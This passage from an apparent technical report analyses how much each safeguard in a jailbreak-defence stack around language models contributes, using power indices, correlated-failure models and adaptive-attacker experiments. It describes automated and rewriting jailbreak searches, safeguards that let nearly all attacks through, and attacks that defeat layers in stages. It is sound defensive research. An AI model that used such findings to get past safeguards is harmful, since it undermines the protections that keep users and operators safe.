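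Suppose 20% of attacks are hard to detect, and any newly built safeguard has an even chance of missing each hard attack but catches all the others. Each safeguard then misses 10% of attacks, but two together miss 5%, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Each further safeguard halves the remaining breaches, whereas with independent misses it would cut them by 90%. The correlation between any two safeguards' misses is 0.44, even though no developer copied another's work and the safeguards miss hard attacks independently of one another.

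*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), extends the model to programs that teams build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the average product of the two gives

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mu_A \mu_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance is lower when different inputs are difficult for the two methods, and it can be negative. In the example, suppose a second kind of safeguard also has an even chance of missing 20% of attacks, but these are attacks the first kind always catches. One safeguard of each kind would then stop every attack. Isolating two teams from each other does not lower the covariance if both train the same kind of classifier on the same examples. Changing one team's method lowers it if different attacks become hard to catch.

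Both models assume that input difficulty stays fixed and that inputs arrive at random. An attacker searching for weaknesses will concentrate on the inputs that are hardest for every safeguard, which makes joint failures more common than the formulas predict from ordinary traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed make a similar point about the limits of the analogy with redundant software.

### Seven safeguards on the same behaviours

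Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failures directly. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak refusal training, and repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The seven were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model itself finds improbable
- an anomaly filter, which looks for unusual characters and fragments of words
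- a guard classifier with 8 billion parameters, which checks both requests and answers
- two probes on the model's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer
- the extra system prompt that primes the model to refuse
- the component that takes a vote over scrambled copies of the request

The researchers set each adjustable threshold so that its safeguard blocked 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. Using 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, they ran an automated search for prompts that succeeded against each safeguard separately, with full knowledge of that safeguard. They ran the searches three times with different random starting points.

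The study distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The first is how often two safeguards fail on the same harmful goals when an attacker tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard. The second is how often two safeguards both let the same prompt through. The third is the breach rate when an attacker faces the whole stack at once, which neither of the first two predicts. The first doesn't determine the second either, since a prompt tailored to get past one safeguard may be easy for another to catch. The correlation identity and the catch-set game both require the second quantity.

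With no safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of behaviours on Vicuna. The guard classifier cut the success rate to 3%, and the scrambled-copy vote cut it to 65%. Each of the other five safeguards left it between 72% and 75%.

Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard classifier, the correlation across behaviours ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These figures are weak evidence of large shared blind spots, because two runs of the same search against the model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.620. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.094.

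Much of the correlation arises because some behaviours are easier to get from the model than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often the unguarded model produced each behaviour, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. When they instead fitted a statistical model to all the results, they attributed 83% of the correlation to difficulty. On Llama-2 the reduction was only 34%. Without safeguards, the search succeeded on about 15% of behaviours for that model, too few to tell whether any pair exceeded the no-defence correlation.

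Eckhardt and Lee predicted this effect, but here the difficulty comes partly from the model that the safeguards surround, so changing the safeguards would not remove it. This difficulty matters less for a power index than it seems to, because the catch-set game includes only attacks that succeed when every safeguard is off.

These results don't rule out shared blind spots among the safeguards. Five of the seven barely reduced the search's success, so searching against any of them was nearly the same as searching against the bare model. The correlation between two such safeguards should therefore be close to 0.620, the correlation between two runs with no defence, whatever the safeguards have in common. The confidence intervals were also wide, with a median width of 0.343, so the study could have missed a moderate shared weakness. The two probes are the pair most likely to share one, because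 they read the same network and were trained on the same data. They had the highest correlation, but the early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections of text apart than at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

The guard classifier's correlations with the other safeguards were among the lowest in the study, at 0.014 to 0.110, but safeguards with low correlations can still fail on the same behaviours. Two safeguards can reach a correlation of 1 only if their miss rates are equal. If one misses 3% and the other 72%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, and it gets that high only when the second misses everything the first misses. The guard classifier and the likelihood filter had a correlation of 0.110, so the filter failed on every behaviour that the guard classifier failed on.

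### The same safeguards on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed then collected the 800 final prompts from all eight searches, one against each safeguard and one against the bare model, and ran every safeguard on all of them. The last column shows how closely the successes with each safeguard matched the successes with no safeguard.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Prompts that succeeded | Correlation with no defence |
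|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Scrambled-copy vote | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard classifier | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The priming prompt and the scrambled-copy vote block nothing outright, but they change the model's answers. Four of the other five safeguards passed nearly all the prompts through unchanged. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked nothing, so they have a correlation of 1.000 both with each other and with the undefended model. Without the undefended model for comparison, their correlation with each other would look like a perfect shared blind spot, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including it.

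A power index avoids this confusion because it gives zero to any safeguard that never changes an outcome. The table is enough to determine most of the ranking, even without the full catch sets. If we treat each safeguard's reduction in successful prompts as a set of catches, the guard classifier catches 72.1 points of the attacks, the scrambled-copy vote 16.5, the middle-layer probe 2.4, the priming prompt 2.2 and the anomaly filter 0.7. Under either index, a safeguard loses at most half of its full credit for an attack for each other safeguard that also catches it. So whatever the overlap, the guard classifier scores at least 61 points, the scrambled-copy vote scores between 5.6 and 16.5, and none of the others scores more than 2.4.

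This calculation is approximate, because two of the safeguards alter answers and can turn some failed attacks into successful ones. It also uses only one of the three runs and one type of attacker, and a second type got past the guard classifier far more often. Still, shared failures could not have changed the top two places for these prompts, because one safeguard provided nearly all the protection. Correlation matters more when several safeguards are about equally good.

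An operator who ranked the middle-layer probe and the anomaly filter by blocks alone would put them in the wrong order on the Llama-2 prompts. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, and its correlation with no defence was 0.965. The anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its correlation was 0.520 because many of those prompts would have succeeded.

When safeguards wrongly refuse harmless requests, shared errors reduce the total number refused. If two safeguards each refuse 10% of harmless requests, together they refuse 19% when their errors are independent and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards for Vicuna, tested one at a time on 100 harmless prompts, refused 60 different prompts between them. Independent errors would have given about 81, although the assembled stack refused more than either figure. A safeguard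 that fails differently from the others is more useful against attacks, but it may also refuse harmless requests that the rest of the stack would have answered.

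## Does the ranking hold when an adaptive attacker faces the assembled stack?

Both indices require each configuration to have one fixed value, whatever order its safeguards run in. The catch-set game also requires that adding a safeguard never lets more attacks through, a property that *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) defines as monotonicity. Both conditions hold if every safeguard only blocks and the requests stay the same. But some safeguards rewrite requests, and an adaptive attacker also changes them by searching for new attacks against the exact configuration in place.

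### The order of the safeguards

The order in which a request passes through the safeguards can change the outcome only when one safeguard alters the text that reaches the next. This order is unrelated to the random orders in the Shapley value.

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 safeguards, alone and in combination. One safeguard adds ten examples of refusals to the user's prompt, and another adds a reminder to answer responsibly. They tried five attacks on each of two models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Applying the examples before the reminder cut breach rates by 30.5% on average, while the opposite order cut them by 21.9%.

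For one attack on GPT-3.5, the difference was much larger. The attack always succeeded with no safeguards, 96% of the time with only the reminder, and 99% of the time with only the examples. With both, it succeeded 22% of the time if the examples came first and 78% if the reminder came first. Under either index, the reminder is therefore worth 40.5 percentage points in the better order and 12.5 in the worse one. The examples are worth three points less than the reminder in both orders, because with only two safeguards, the gap between their values always equals the gap between their solo contributions. But a third safeguard worth 25 points would rank last in the better order and first in the worse one.

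*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) defines a game in which every ordering of a coalition has its own value, and presents two extensions of the Shapley value to such games. For seven safeguards, counting each order separately raises the number of configurations from 128 to 13,700. An operator can usually avoid this increase by choosing one running order and switching safeguards on and off within it, but the ranking then applies only to that order. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who ran their seven-layer stack in a single order, likewise warn that the same components in another sequence are a different system.

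### When an extra safeguard adds nothing

Luo and Han also published results for every combination of three components: a pair of input guards, the reminder, and a pair of output guards that read both the request and the answer. Requests always passed through them in that order.

| Configuration | Average reduction in breach rate |
|---|---|
| Input guards | 82.3% |
| Reminder | 18.1% |
| Output guards | 83.7% |
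| Input guards and reminder | 85.6% |
| Input guards and output guards | 94.6% |
| Reminder and output guards | 83.7% |
| All three | 96.7% |

This is enough to calculate both indices.

| Component | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Input guards | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| Output guards | 43.2 | 44.6 |
| Reminder | 5.9 | 7.3 |

The two pairs of guards are practically tied, and the reminder is far behind. Most of the reminder's score comes from the 18.1 points it adds when it runs alone. It adds 3.3 points when only the input guards are on, 2.1 when both pairs are on, and nothing when only the output guards are on.

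That last figure is an average of gains and losses. Adding the reminder to the output guards raised the breach rate in five of the ten combinations of attack and model, and lowered it in three. The largest increases were from 4% to 10% and from 9% to 15%. Each rate comes from only 100 harmful goals, and the models' answers varied at random, so chance could explain increases of this size. This is weak evidence that the reminder does harm, but an operator who already has both output guards has little reason to add it.

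The published figures contain one inconsistency. Two of the attacks never succeeded when only the input guards were on, but they succeeded on 1% to 3% of goals when the output guards were on too. Adding guards that only block shouldn't let more attacks through on the same prompts, and the paper doesn't explain why it did. Setting those rates to zero would change each index by at most about 0.3 points.

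Combining safeguards can also break one of them outright. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test of four defences for the stored memory of AI agents. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one component lost its access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the component crashed, and they warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

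### Predicted and measured breach rates

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the results for each assembled stack with a prediction based on separate tests of its safeguards. The prediction counts a harmful behaviour as breached only if the automated prompt search succeeded on it against every safeguard separately. The guard classifier blocks so much that it hides the effects of the other six safeguards, so they also tested those six without it, along with four pairs. These are the results on Vicuna.

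| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly filter and scrambled-copy vote | 65% | 59% | 66% |

The six-safeguard stack had a breach rate of 57.3%, higher than the predicted 47.3%. Its best member alone had a rate of 64.7%, so adding the other five safeguards lowered the rate by 7.4 points, less than half the predicted 17.4. Each pair did slightly worse than its stronger member, but by less than three points in 300 attempts, so the weaker member probably added nothing.

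Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between members. Much of it may instead come from luck in the search. Two independent runs against the unguarded model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, and their results have a correlation of 0.620. By the formula for joint misses, both runs succeed on

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

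of behaviours. This equals the prediction for the two probes, although neither probe noticeably reduced the search's success. With six members there are more searches that can fail by chance, so the prediction should be even further off. An operator who builds catch sets from separate attacks would make the same mistake, because each unlucky search would go into the log as a block.

The gap also appeared on Llama-2, where the six-safeguard stack had a breach rate of 6.3%, against a predicted 1.3%. The priming prompt alone did about as well, at 5.3%. None of 300 attempts got through all seven safeguards.

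Even so, the guard classifier still ranks first on Vicuna in the assembled stack. It lowers the breach rate by 71 points when it is the only safeguard and by 55 when the other six are on. If adding a safeguard never raises the breach rate, the classifier's contribution in every other configuration must be between about 54 and 72 points, and so must its Banzhaf and Shapley indices. That leaves at most about 17 points of Shapley value for the other six safeguards combined.

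### Refusals that no safeguard produces alone

The separate tests were a worse guide to false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written to match the harmful ones and another 400 close to the boundary of what models refuse. They counted a refusal by the model itself as a block.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Matched prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
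| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Scrambled-copy vote | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard classifier | 26% | 35% |
| Priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from the members | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The assembled stack refused all 60 of the matched harmless prompts that at least one member refused alone, and 23 more that no member refused alone. Chance in an attack search can't explain the 23 extra refusals, because no search was run on the harmless prompts and all three runs gave the same result. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the priming prompt and the scrambled-copy vote, which both change how the model answers and together can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

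Each of those 23 prompts has an empty catch set, so the simple game would count it as answered. The full game, with a measured refusal rate for every configuration, would attribute the refusals to the safeguards that jointly cause them. If the priming prompt and the vote were jointly responsible for all 23, each would receive 11.5 points under both indices, in addition to its separate refusals. The study did not measure refusal rates for the smaller configurations, which would be needed to confirm this.

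Removing the guard classifier would hardly help harmless users of this stack. The classifier alone raises the false refusal rate from 8% to 26%, but the other six safeguards refuse 82% of the matched prompts without it. Its leave-one-out contribution is one more false refusal per hundred prompts and 55 fewer breaches per hundred attacks.

### A safeguard that may have helped the attacker

The clearest candidate for a negative contribution is the scrambled-copy vote on Llama-2. The prompt search succeeded on 15% of behaviours with no safeguard and on 50% with the vote in place. At face value, the vote's solo contribution is −35 points.

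Most of that difference arose because the search against the vote found stronger prompts than the search against the bare model did. Alotaibi and Ahmed separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of the vote by running the same prompts with and without the vote.

| Prompts from the search against | Breach rate with no safeguard | Breach rate with the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The bare Llama-2 model | 15% | 17% |
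| Llama-2 with the vote | 42% | 53% |
| The bare Vicuna model | 76% | 54% |
| Vicuna with the vote | 74% | 60% |

The vote's apparent harm on Llama-2 shrinks to 2 points for one set and 11 for the other when the prompts are identical. The 11 points come from 23 behaviours that breached only with the vote and 12 that breached only without it, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. The vote clearly helped on Vicuna.

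This safeguard could plausibly do harm. The vote relies on scrambling to disrupt an attack, so that most copies lead to refusals. If scrambling disrupts the model's refusals instead, most copies get a compliant answer and the majority vote returns one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed found results consistent with this but did not isolate the cause.

The table also shows that the 15% figure for the bare model was too low. An attacker who already had the prompts from the other search would have succeeded on 42% of behaviours. Every safeguard's solo contribution on Llama-2 depends on that baseline, so a weak search against the bare model distorts them all.

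### Two attackers, two rankings

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on Vicuna with a different kind of attacker, a language model that reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. With no safeguards, it succeeded on 22% of behaviours, compared with 74% for the prompt search. But it got past the guard classifier 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the prompt search.

The next table shows each safeguard's solo contribution in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the study's paired counts and treats a behaviour as breached if either attacker succeeded on it in the same run.

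| Safeguard | Prompt search | Rewriting attacker | Either attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier | 71 | 3 | 55 |
| Scrambled-copy vote | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Priming prompt | −1 | 15 | 0 |
| Middle-layer probe | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Early-layer probe | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Likelihood filter | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Anomaly filter | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Differences of a few points could be due to chance. The guard classifier drops from a clear first place to the same level as safeguards that do almost nothing, and the priming prompt rises from the bottom group to first.

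The prompt search evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour, thirty times as many as the rewriting attacker's 24. The priming prompt's 15 points may only mean that the rewriting attacker stopped too soon, since the longer search overcame the same safeguard completely. The difference in budget can't explain the guard classifier's result, because the rewriting attacker got past it more often despite its smaller budget. In 55 of 300 attempts only the rewriting attacker got through, and in 6 only the prompt search did.

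The original order returns when the attacker can use both methods. Without safeguards, at least one method succeeds on 76% of behaviours. The guard classifier reduces this to 21%, so its solo contribution is 55 points, and the vote is second with 7. The guard scored low under the rewriting attacker partly because that attacker seldom succeeded even without safeguards, which left little for any safeguard to prevent.

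The likelihood filter is a more extreme case. It blocked every prompt that contained one fixed machine-generated string, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the search. Without safeguards, prompts with the string succeeded 32% of the time and fluent prompts 74%. The filter lowered these rates to 0% and 72%. In an operator's log with equal numbers of each, the filter lowers the average breach rate from 53% to 36%, a solo contribution of 17 points. Against an attacker who uses whichever method works better, it lowers the rate only from 74% to 72%, a contribution of 2 points.

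A ranking can also depend on the model. The likelihood filter, the anomaly filter and the guard classifier read only the prompt, and each had the same block rate on prompts optimised for Vicuna as on prompts optimised for Llama-2. The middle-layer probe reads the model's activations, and it blocked none of the fluent prompts on Vicuna but 49% on Llama-2.

Some comparisons carry over between models. Luo and Han chose three combinations of safeguards using older models, then tested them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with a largely new set of harmful goals. The combinations still cut breach rates by 85% to 100%, and they ranked in the same order on both models. But Luo and Han used the same five types of attack as before, which they had selected for their success against undefended models, so the test may have missed attacks aimed at particular safeguards.

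### Why each configuration needs its own attack

Let $b(a, S)$ be the breach rate of attack $a$ against configuration $S$. If attack $a$ makes up a fixed share $q_a$ of the log, the value of a configuration is an average:

$$v(S) = \sum_a q_a \left[ b(a, \emptyset) - b(a, S) \right]$$

An adaptive attacker picks the attack that works best against whatever is switched on, which gives

$$v(S) = \max_a b(a, \emptyset) - \max_a b(a, S)$$

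The share of attempts that the configuration stops is then the minimum of $1 - b(a, S)$ over all attacks. The attack that achieves this minimum can differ between configurations, so the operator can't get the values from a single log and has to attack each configuration separately.

An operator can score each logged attack separately and combine the scores when using an average, as with the ten-attack log, but not when using a minimum. With a minimum, the formulas $1/c$ and $1/2^{c-1}$ also no longer give a safeguard's score. The earlier game in which attackers switched between known routes also used the attacker's best choice, but only from a fixed list of routes, whereas an adaptive attacker can add new ones.

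No search finds every attack, so a measured breach rate is only a lower bound on the rate an attacker could achieve. Because an index is built from differences between breach rates, a missed attack can make it too high or too low. A safeguard's solo contribution comes out too small if the search misses the best attack on the bare model, and too large if it misses the best attack on the guarded model.

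A safeguard that only blocks can't raise the breach rate of any one attack, so adding it can't raise the maximum over all attacks. If the measured maximum rises, the search against the smaller configuration was too weak. On Llama-2, for example, the search succeeded on 30% of behaviours with the middle-layer probe in place but on only 15% without it. Each search against a safeguard had more time because it continued from the prompts found against the bare model. An operator can correct such a result by trying every known attack on every configuration and keeping the highest rate for each.

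Repeating one kind of search may still not be enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the prompts found for each safeguard on all the others. Excluding the guard classifier, prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time against the safeguard they were designed for and 69.5% against the rest. Tailoring the search to a safeguard gained only about two percentage points, while changing the kind of attacker made a sixfold difference for the guard classifier. The small gain from tailoring probably doesn't generalise, because four of the seven safeguards let nearly every prompt through unchanged, leaving the search nothing to adapt to.

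An attack on one safeguard can also change the scores of the others. Istrate, Bonchiş and Brînduşescu (2019), in *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability*, study games in which each player takes part with some probability, called its reliability. Their "full credit" game divides credit for scientific papers among authors, and a group gets credit for every paper that at least one of its members helped write. This is the catch-set game with papers in place of attacks. They prove that a player's Shapley value falls as the reliability of its co-authors rises, and that removing co-authors never lowers that value.

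For two safeguards that catch the same attacks with independent reliabilities $p_x$ and $p_y$, the Shapley value of $x$ is

$$\phi_x = p_x\left(1 - \frac{p_y}{2}\right)$$

If safeguards $x$ and $y$ are both 90% reliable, each scores 0.495. Suppose an attacker finds a method that cuts $y$'s reliability to 30% and leaves $x$ alone. Then $x$'s score rises to 0.765, although $x$ hasn't improved and the breach rate has gone from 1% to 7%. A rising score can therefore be a sign that a backup has failed. If the attacker's method works on both safeguards at once, both scores can fall.

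Attackers may also try to defeat the layers one after another. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite research in which attackers defeated a pipeline of safeguards in stages.

### Optimising the defence without a ranking

A defender who can list every option open to the attacker may be able to skip the power index. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, calculate the best defence of a computer network directly. Their networks consist of security controls joined in series, where the attacker must get through each in turn, or in parallel, where getting through any one is enough.

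Each attempt on control $e$ takes time $\ell_e$. It succeeds with a known probability that never rises after a failure, and after a set number of failures the control locks the attacker out. The attacker can switch to another available control at any time. Reaching the target after total time $T$ earns the attacker $e^{-\lambda T}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks, and never reaching it earns nothing. The defender has a fixed total amount of delay to divide among the controls and solves

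$$\min_{\ell} \max_{\pi} \; E\left[e^{-\lambda T}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the attacker's plan, including how to respond to each failure.

*Security Games with Layered Defenses* (Ling, Černý and colleagues, 2026), the model's forerunner, gives a small example of why switching between controls matters. An attacker breaks through one control with probability 0.8 on the first attempt and 0.6 on the second, and through another with probability 0.7. The attacker should try the first control, then switch to the other if that fails. This succeeds within two attempts 94% of the time, compared with 92% for trying the first control twice.

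The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the network, but Tan and colleagues prove that a simple rule is optimal. The attacker calculates a number called a Gittins index for every available control and always tries the control with the highest index. A control's index is the smallest alternative reward for which the attacker would abandon that control, and it depends only on the control's record of failures and what lies beyond it. The Gittins index ranks the attacker's options at each moment, whereas a power index ranks the defender's safeguards.

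To improve the defence, the algorithm calculates how much a small change in each control's delay would change the attacker's expected reward. It shifts delay towards the controls where it lowers that reward most, recalculates the attacker's best response, and repeats. These sensitivities are closer to leave-one-out contributions than to Banzhaf or Shapley values, because they describe small changes to the defence in place and do not depend on configurations that the defender would never run.

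Ling and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains when the defender prepares for the wrong kind of attacker. In one set of simulated networks with five routes, they tuned the defence against a simple attacker who always takes the most promising next step. The defender would have expected this attacker to earn 0.15 on average, but an optimal attacker earned 0.51. Against a defence designed for an optimal attacker, the optimal attacker earned only 0.27. They also prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit to how exploitable a defence tuned to the simple attacker can be. A guard-stack ranking based on old attacks carries a similar risk.

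The method doesn't transfer easily to safeguards around a language model. It needs the success probability of every attempt, and it treats the controls as independent, whereas learned classifiers miss many of the same attacks. The method also assumes that an attacker keeps any progress made, while a jailbreak prompt has to get past every safeguard each time. Tan and colleagues show that the problem becomes computationally hard if the network can also contain parallel branches, all of which the attacker must defeat, in any order.

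The model better fits defences that act on accounts, because operators can slow down or suspend suspicious users, which corresponds to the model's delays and lockouts. Tan and colleagues note that $\ell_e$ can also stand for the rate at which the defender detects the attacker and ends the whole attack. An operator with estimates of those rates could use the method to decide where closer monitoring would help most.

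## How would one measure the indices, and how precisely?

To calculate either index for a stack of seven safeguards, an operator needs a breach rate for each of its 128 configurations. The operator can replay a fixed log of attacks or search for new attacks against every configuration. Replay takes far less work, but it measures protection only against the attacks in the log.

### Replaying a log

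Replay has four steps:

1. Run every logged attack against the model with all safeguards off, and keep the attacks that succeed.
2. Run every filter on each of these attacks, even if another filter has already blocked it. An output classifier checks the answer that the unguarded model gave.
3. Write down each attack's catch set.
4. For each configuration, count the attacks that none of its safeguards catch, and divide by the total to get the breach rate.

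With 800 successful prompts and seven filters, an operator needs 800 answers from the model and 5,600 filter verdicts. The operator can then calculate the results for all 128 configurations from these, without running the model again.

This works only if the filters do not change the model's answers. In the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the priming prompt and the scrambled-copy vote both change them. An operator could still replay most of that stack by generating four answers to each prompt, one with neither safeguard, one with each alone, and one with both. The other five safeguards have 32 configurations, which makes 4 × 32 = 128 configurations in total. The guard classifier would have to check all four answers, since it reads the model's output as well as the prompt.

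Every configuration faces the same prompts, so luck in an attack search can't create differences between them. The main uncertainty is whether the log is a fair sample. In the ten-attack log, the input filter had a Banzhaf score of 0.25 per attack. If those ten attacks were a random sample, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 0.07. With 1,000 attacks in the same proportions, it would be 0.007.

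A longer log doesn't help if attackers have changed their methods. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections against each defence, tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence and never with the filter on. Attacks from a new search against the filter succeeded 8.2% of the time, a weakness that replaying the fixed set would have missed.

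### Searching afresh

To measure protection against an adaptive attacker, the operator switches on one configuration, searches for prompts that defeat it, grades the resulting answers, and repeats the search from new random starting points. The operator then does the same for every other configuration, with the same search budget.

The prompt search in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per harmful behaviour. With 100 behaviours and three repetitions, that is 216,000 candidates per configuration. For all 128 configurations, the total is

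$$128 \times 216{,}000 \approx 27.6 \text{ million}$$

This is 16 times as many as the study used for its eight separate searches. The amount of computation would rise by an even larger factor, because the search must test each candidate on several scrambled copies whenever the vote is on. With the rewriting attacker's 24 candidates per behaviour, the total would be only about 920,000.

After the searches, the operator should also try all 38,400 final prompts on every configuration, in case a search missed a good attack. Replay makes this feasible because four answers to each prompt cover all 128 configurations.

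### The Banzhaf value as a main effect

There is a cheaper way to estimate the Banzhaf value, because it is also a standard quantity in the design of experiments. Grouping the terms of its definition by whether safeguard $i$ is on gives

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \not\ni i} b(S) \;-\; \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \ni i} b(S)$$

where $b(S)$ is the breach rate of configuration $S$. The Banzhaf value is the average breach rate with the safeguard off minus the average with it on. In the ten-attack log, the breach rate averages 45% over the four configurations without the input filter and 20% over the four with it. The difference is 25 points, as before.

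Statisticians call this difference a main effect in a two-level factorial experiment, where each factor has two settings and the experimenter tries every combination. Marichal and Mathonet describe the same equivalence in terms of regression. If we fit the value of every configuration as a constant plus one coefficient for each safeguard that is on, the least-squares coefficients are the Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf interaction index for two safeguards is twice the usual two-factor interaction, which statisticians halve by convention.

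The Shapley value has no such shortcut, because no way of sampling configurations makes it equal the difference between two plain averages (Wang and Jia, 2022, *Data Banzhaf*).

### A design with 16 configurations

Experimenters often save money by running only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. For seven safeguards, a standard design uses 16:

- Switch safeguards 1 to 4 through all 16 of their combinations.
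- Turn safeguard 5 on whenever an odd number of safeguards 1, 2 and 3 are on.
- Turn safeguard 6 on whenever an odd number of safeguards 2, 3 and 4 are on.
- Turn safeguard 7 on whenever an odd number of safeguards 1, 3 and 4 are on.

Each safeguard is then on in eight configurations and off in eight, and each pair of safeguards appears equally often in all four on/off combinations. The design includes both the empty stack and the full one. The difference between the average breach rates with a safeguard on and with it off estimates its Banzhaf value, and interactions between two safeguards don't distort the estimate.

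Interactions among three safeguards can distort the design's scores, and the one-block rule produces many such interactions. Suppose safeguards 2, 3 and 5 each catch an attack and the others miss it. In this design, whenever those three are off, safeguard 1 is off too. The attack succeeds in only two of the 16 configurations, both without safeguard 1. The design gives safeguard 1 a score of 1/4, the same as each of the three that catch the attack, although its true value is zero. For 28 of the 35 possible groups of three safeguards, the design gives false credit to a fourth in this way.

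The shortcut is safe when few attacks have three or more safeguards in their catch sets, or when one safeguard stops most of the attacks, as the guard classifier did on Vicuna against the prompt search. It also works on the log scale if the safeguards fail independently, because their contributions then add up. Otherwise, an operator can run the 64 of the 128 configurations that have an even number of safeguards on. The error from interactions is then at most 1/32 for any single attack.

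### How precise are the estimates?

Suppose an operator makes 300 attempts on each configuration, and about half succeed. If the attempts are independent, each breach rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

A leave-one-out contribution is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single rate. A Banzhaf value estimated from $R$ configurations is the difference between two averages of $R/2$ rates each, so its standard error is $2 \times 0.029/\sqrt{R}$.

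| Measurement for all seven safeguards | Configurations | Candidate prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8 | 1.7 million | 0.041 |
| Banzhaf, from 16 | 16 | 3.5 million | 0.014 |
| Banzhaf, from 64 | 64 | 13.8 million | 0.007 |
| Banzhaf, from all | 128 | 27.6 million | 0.005 |
| Shapley, from all | 128 | 27.6 million | 0.009 |

The 16-configuration design takes twice as many attempts as leave-one-out but has about a third of the error, because every breach rate contributes to all seven estimates. An operator would need eight times as many attempts on each configuration to make the leave-one-out contributions equally precise. The Shapley value is less precise than the Banzhaf value because it puts more weight on a few configurations, especially those with the fewest and the most safeguards.

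Some of the Banzhaf value's precision comes from averaging over configurations that the operator seldom runs. If each of the other safeguards is on 99% of the time, the operator can weight the same 128 breach rates to reflect this, but the standard error of the estimate then rises to 0.038, almost as high as for leave-one-out.

The attempts aren't independent, because three attacks on the same behaviour tend to have the same outcome. Using the same 100 behaviours in every configuration makes the difference between two rates more precise, because the effects of easy and hard behaviours largely cancel out. With correlations of around 0.6, like those on Vicuna, the standard error of a leave-one-out contribution falls from 0.04 to just under 0.03. This standard error applies to those behaviours and others like them, against the same kind of attacker.

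### Why not sample configurations at random?

In large games, analysts usually estimate power indices by random sampling. *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games* (Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo, 2018) draws random coalitions that contain a given player and calculates the share in which that player is critical. The estimate is right on average, and its error depends on the number of samples, not on the number of players. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, 738 samples are enough to keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. But for each safeguard in a stack of seven, the other six have only 64 possible configurations, so an operator might as well measure them all.

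Drawing 16 configurations at random is also much worse than choosing them by design. Suppose the breach rate is 65% whenever the guard classifier is off and 2% whenever it is on. To evaluate a weaker safeguard, an operator picks eight random configurations with it and eight without it. By chance, the guard classifier might be on in five of the eight with the safeguard and three of the eight without it. The weaker safeguard would seem to lower the breach rate by 16 percentage points even if it did nothing. An imbalance of this size is typical of random draws. The 16-configuration design prevents it by having the guard classifier on in exactly four configurations of each group.

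### Rankings under noise

Wang and Jia studied a similar problem in machine learning. They treated training examples as players, and the value of a set of examples was the accuracy of a model trained on it. Training involves random choices, so the same set can produce different accuracies. They calculated values for 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five separate runs. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. (A correlation of 1 means the same order every time, and 0 means no relation.)

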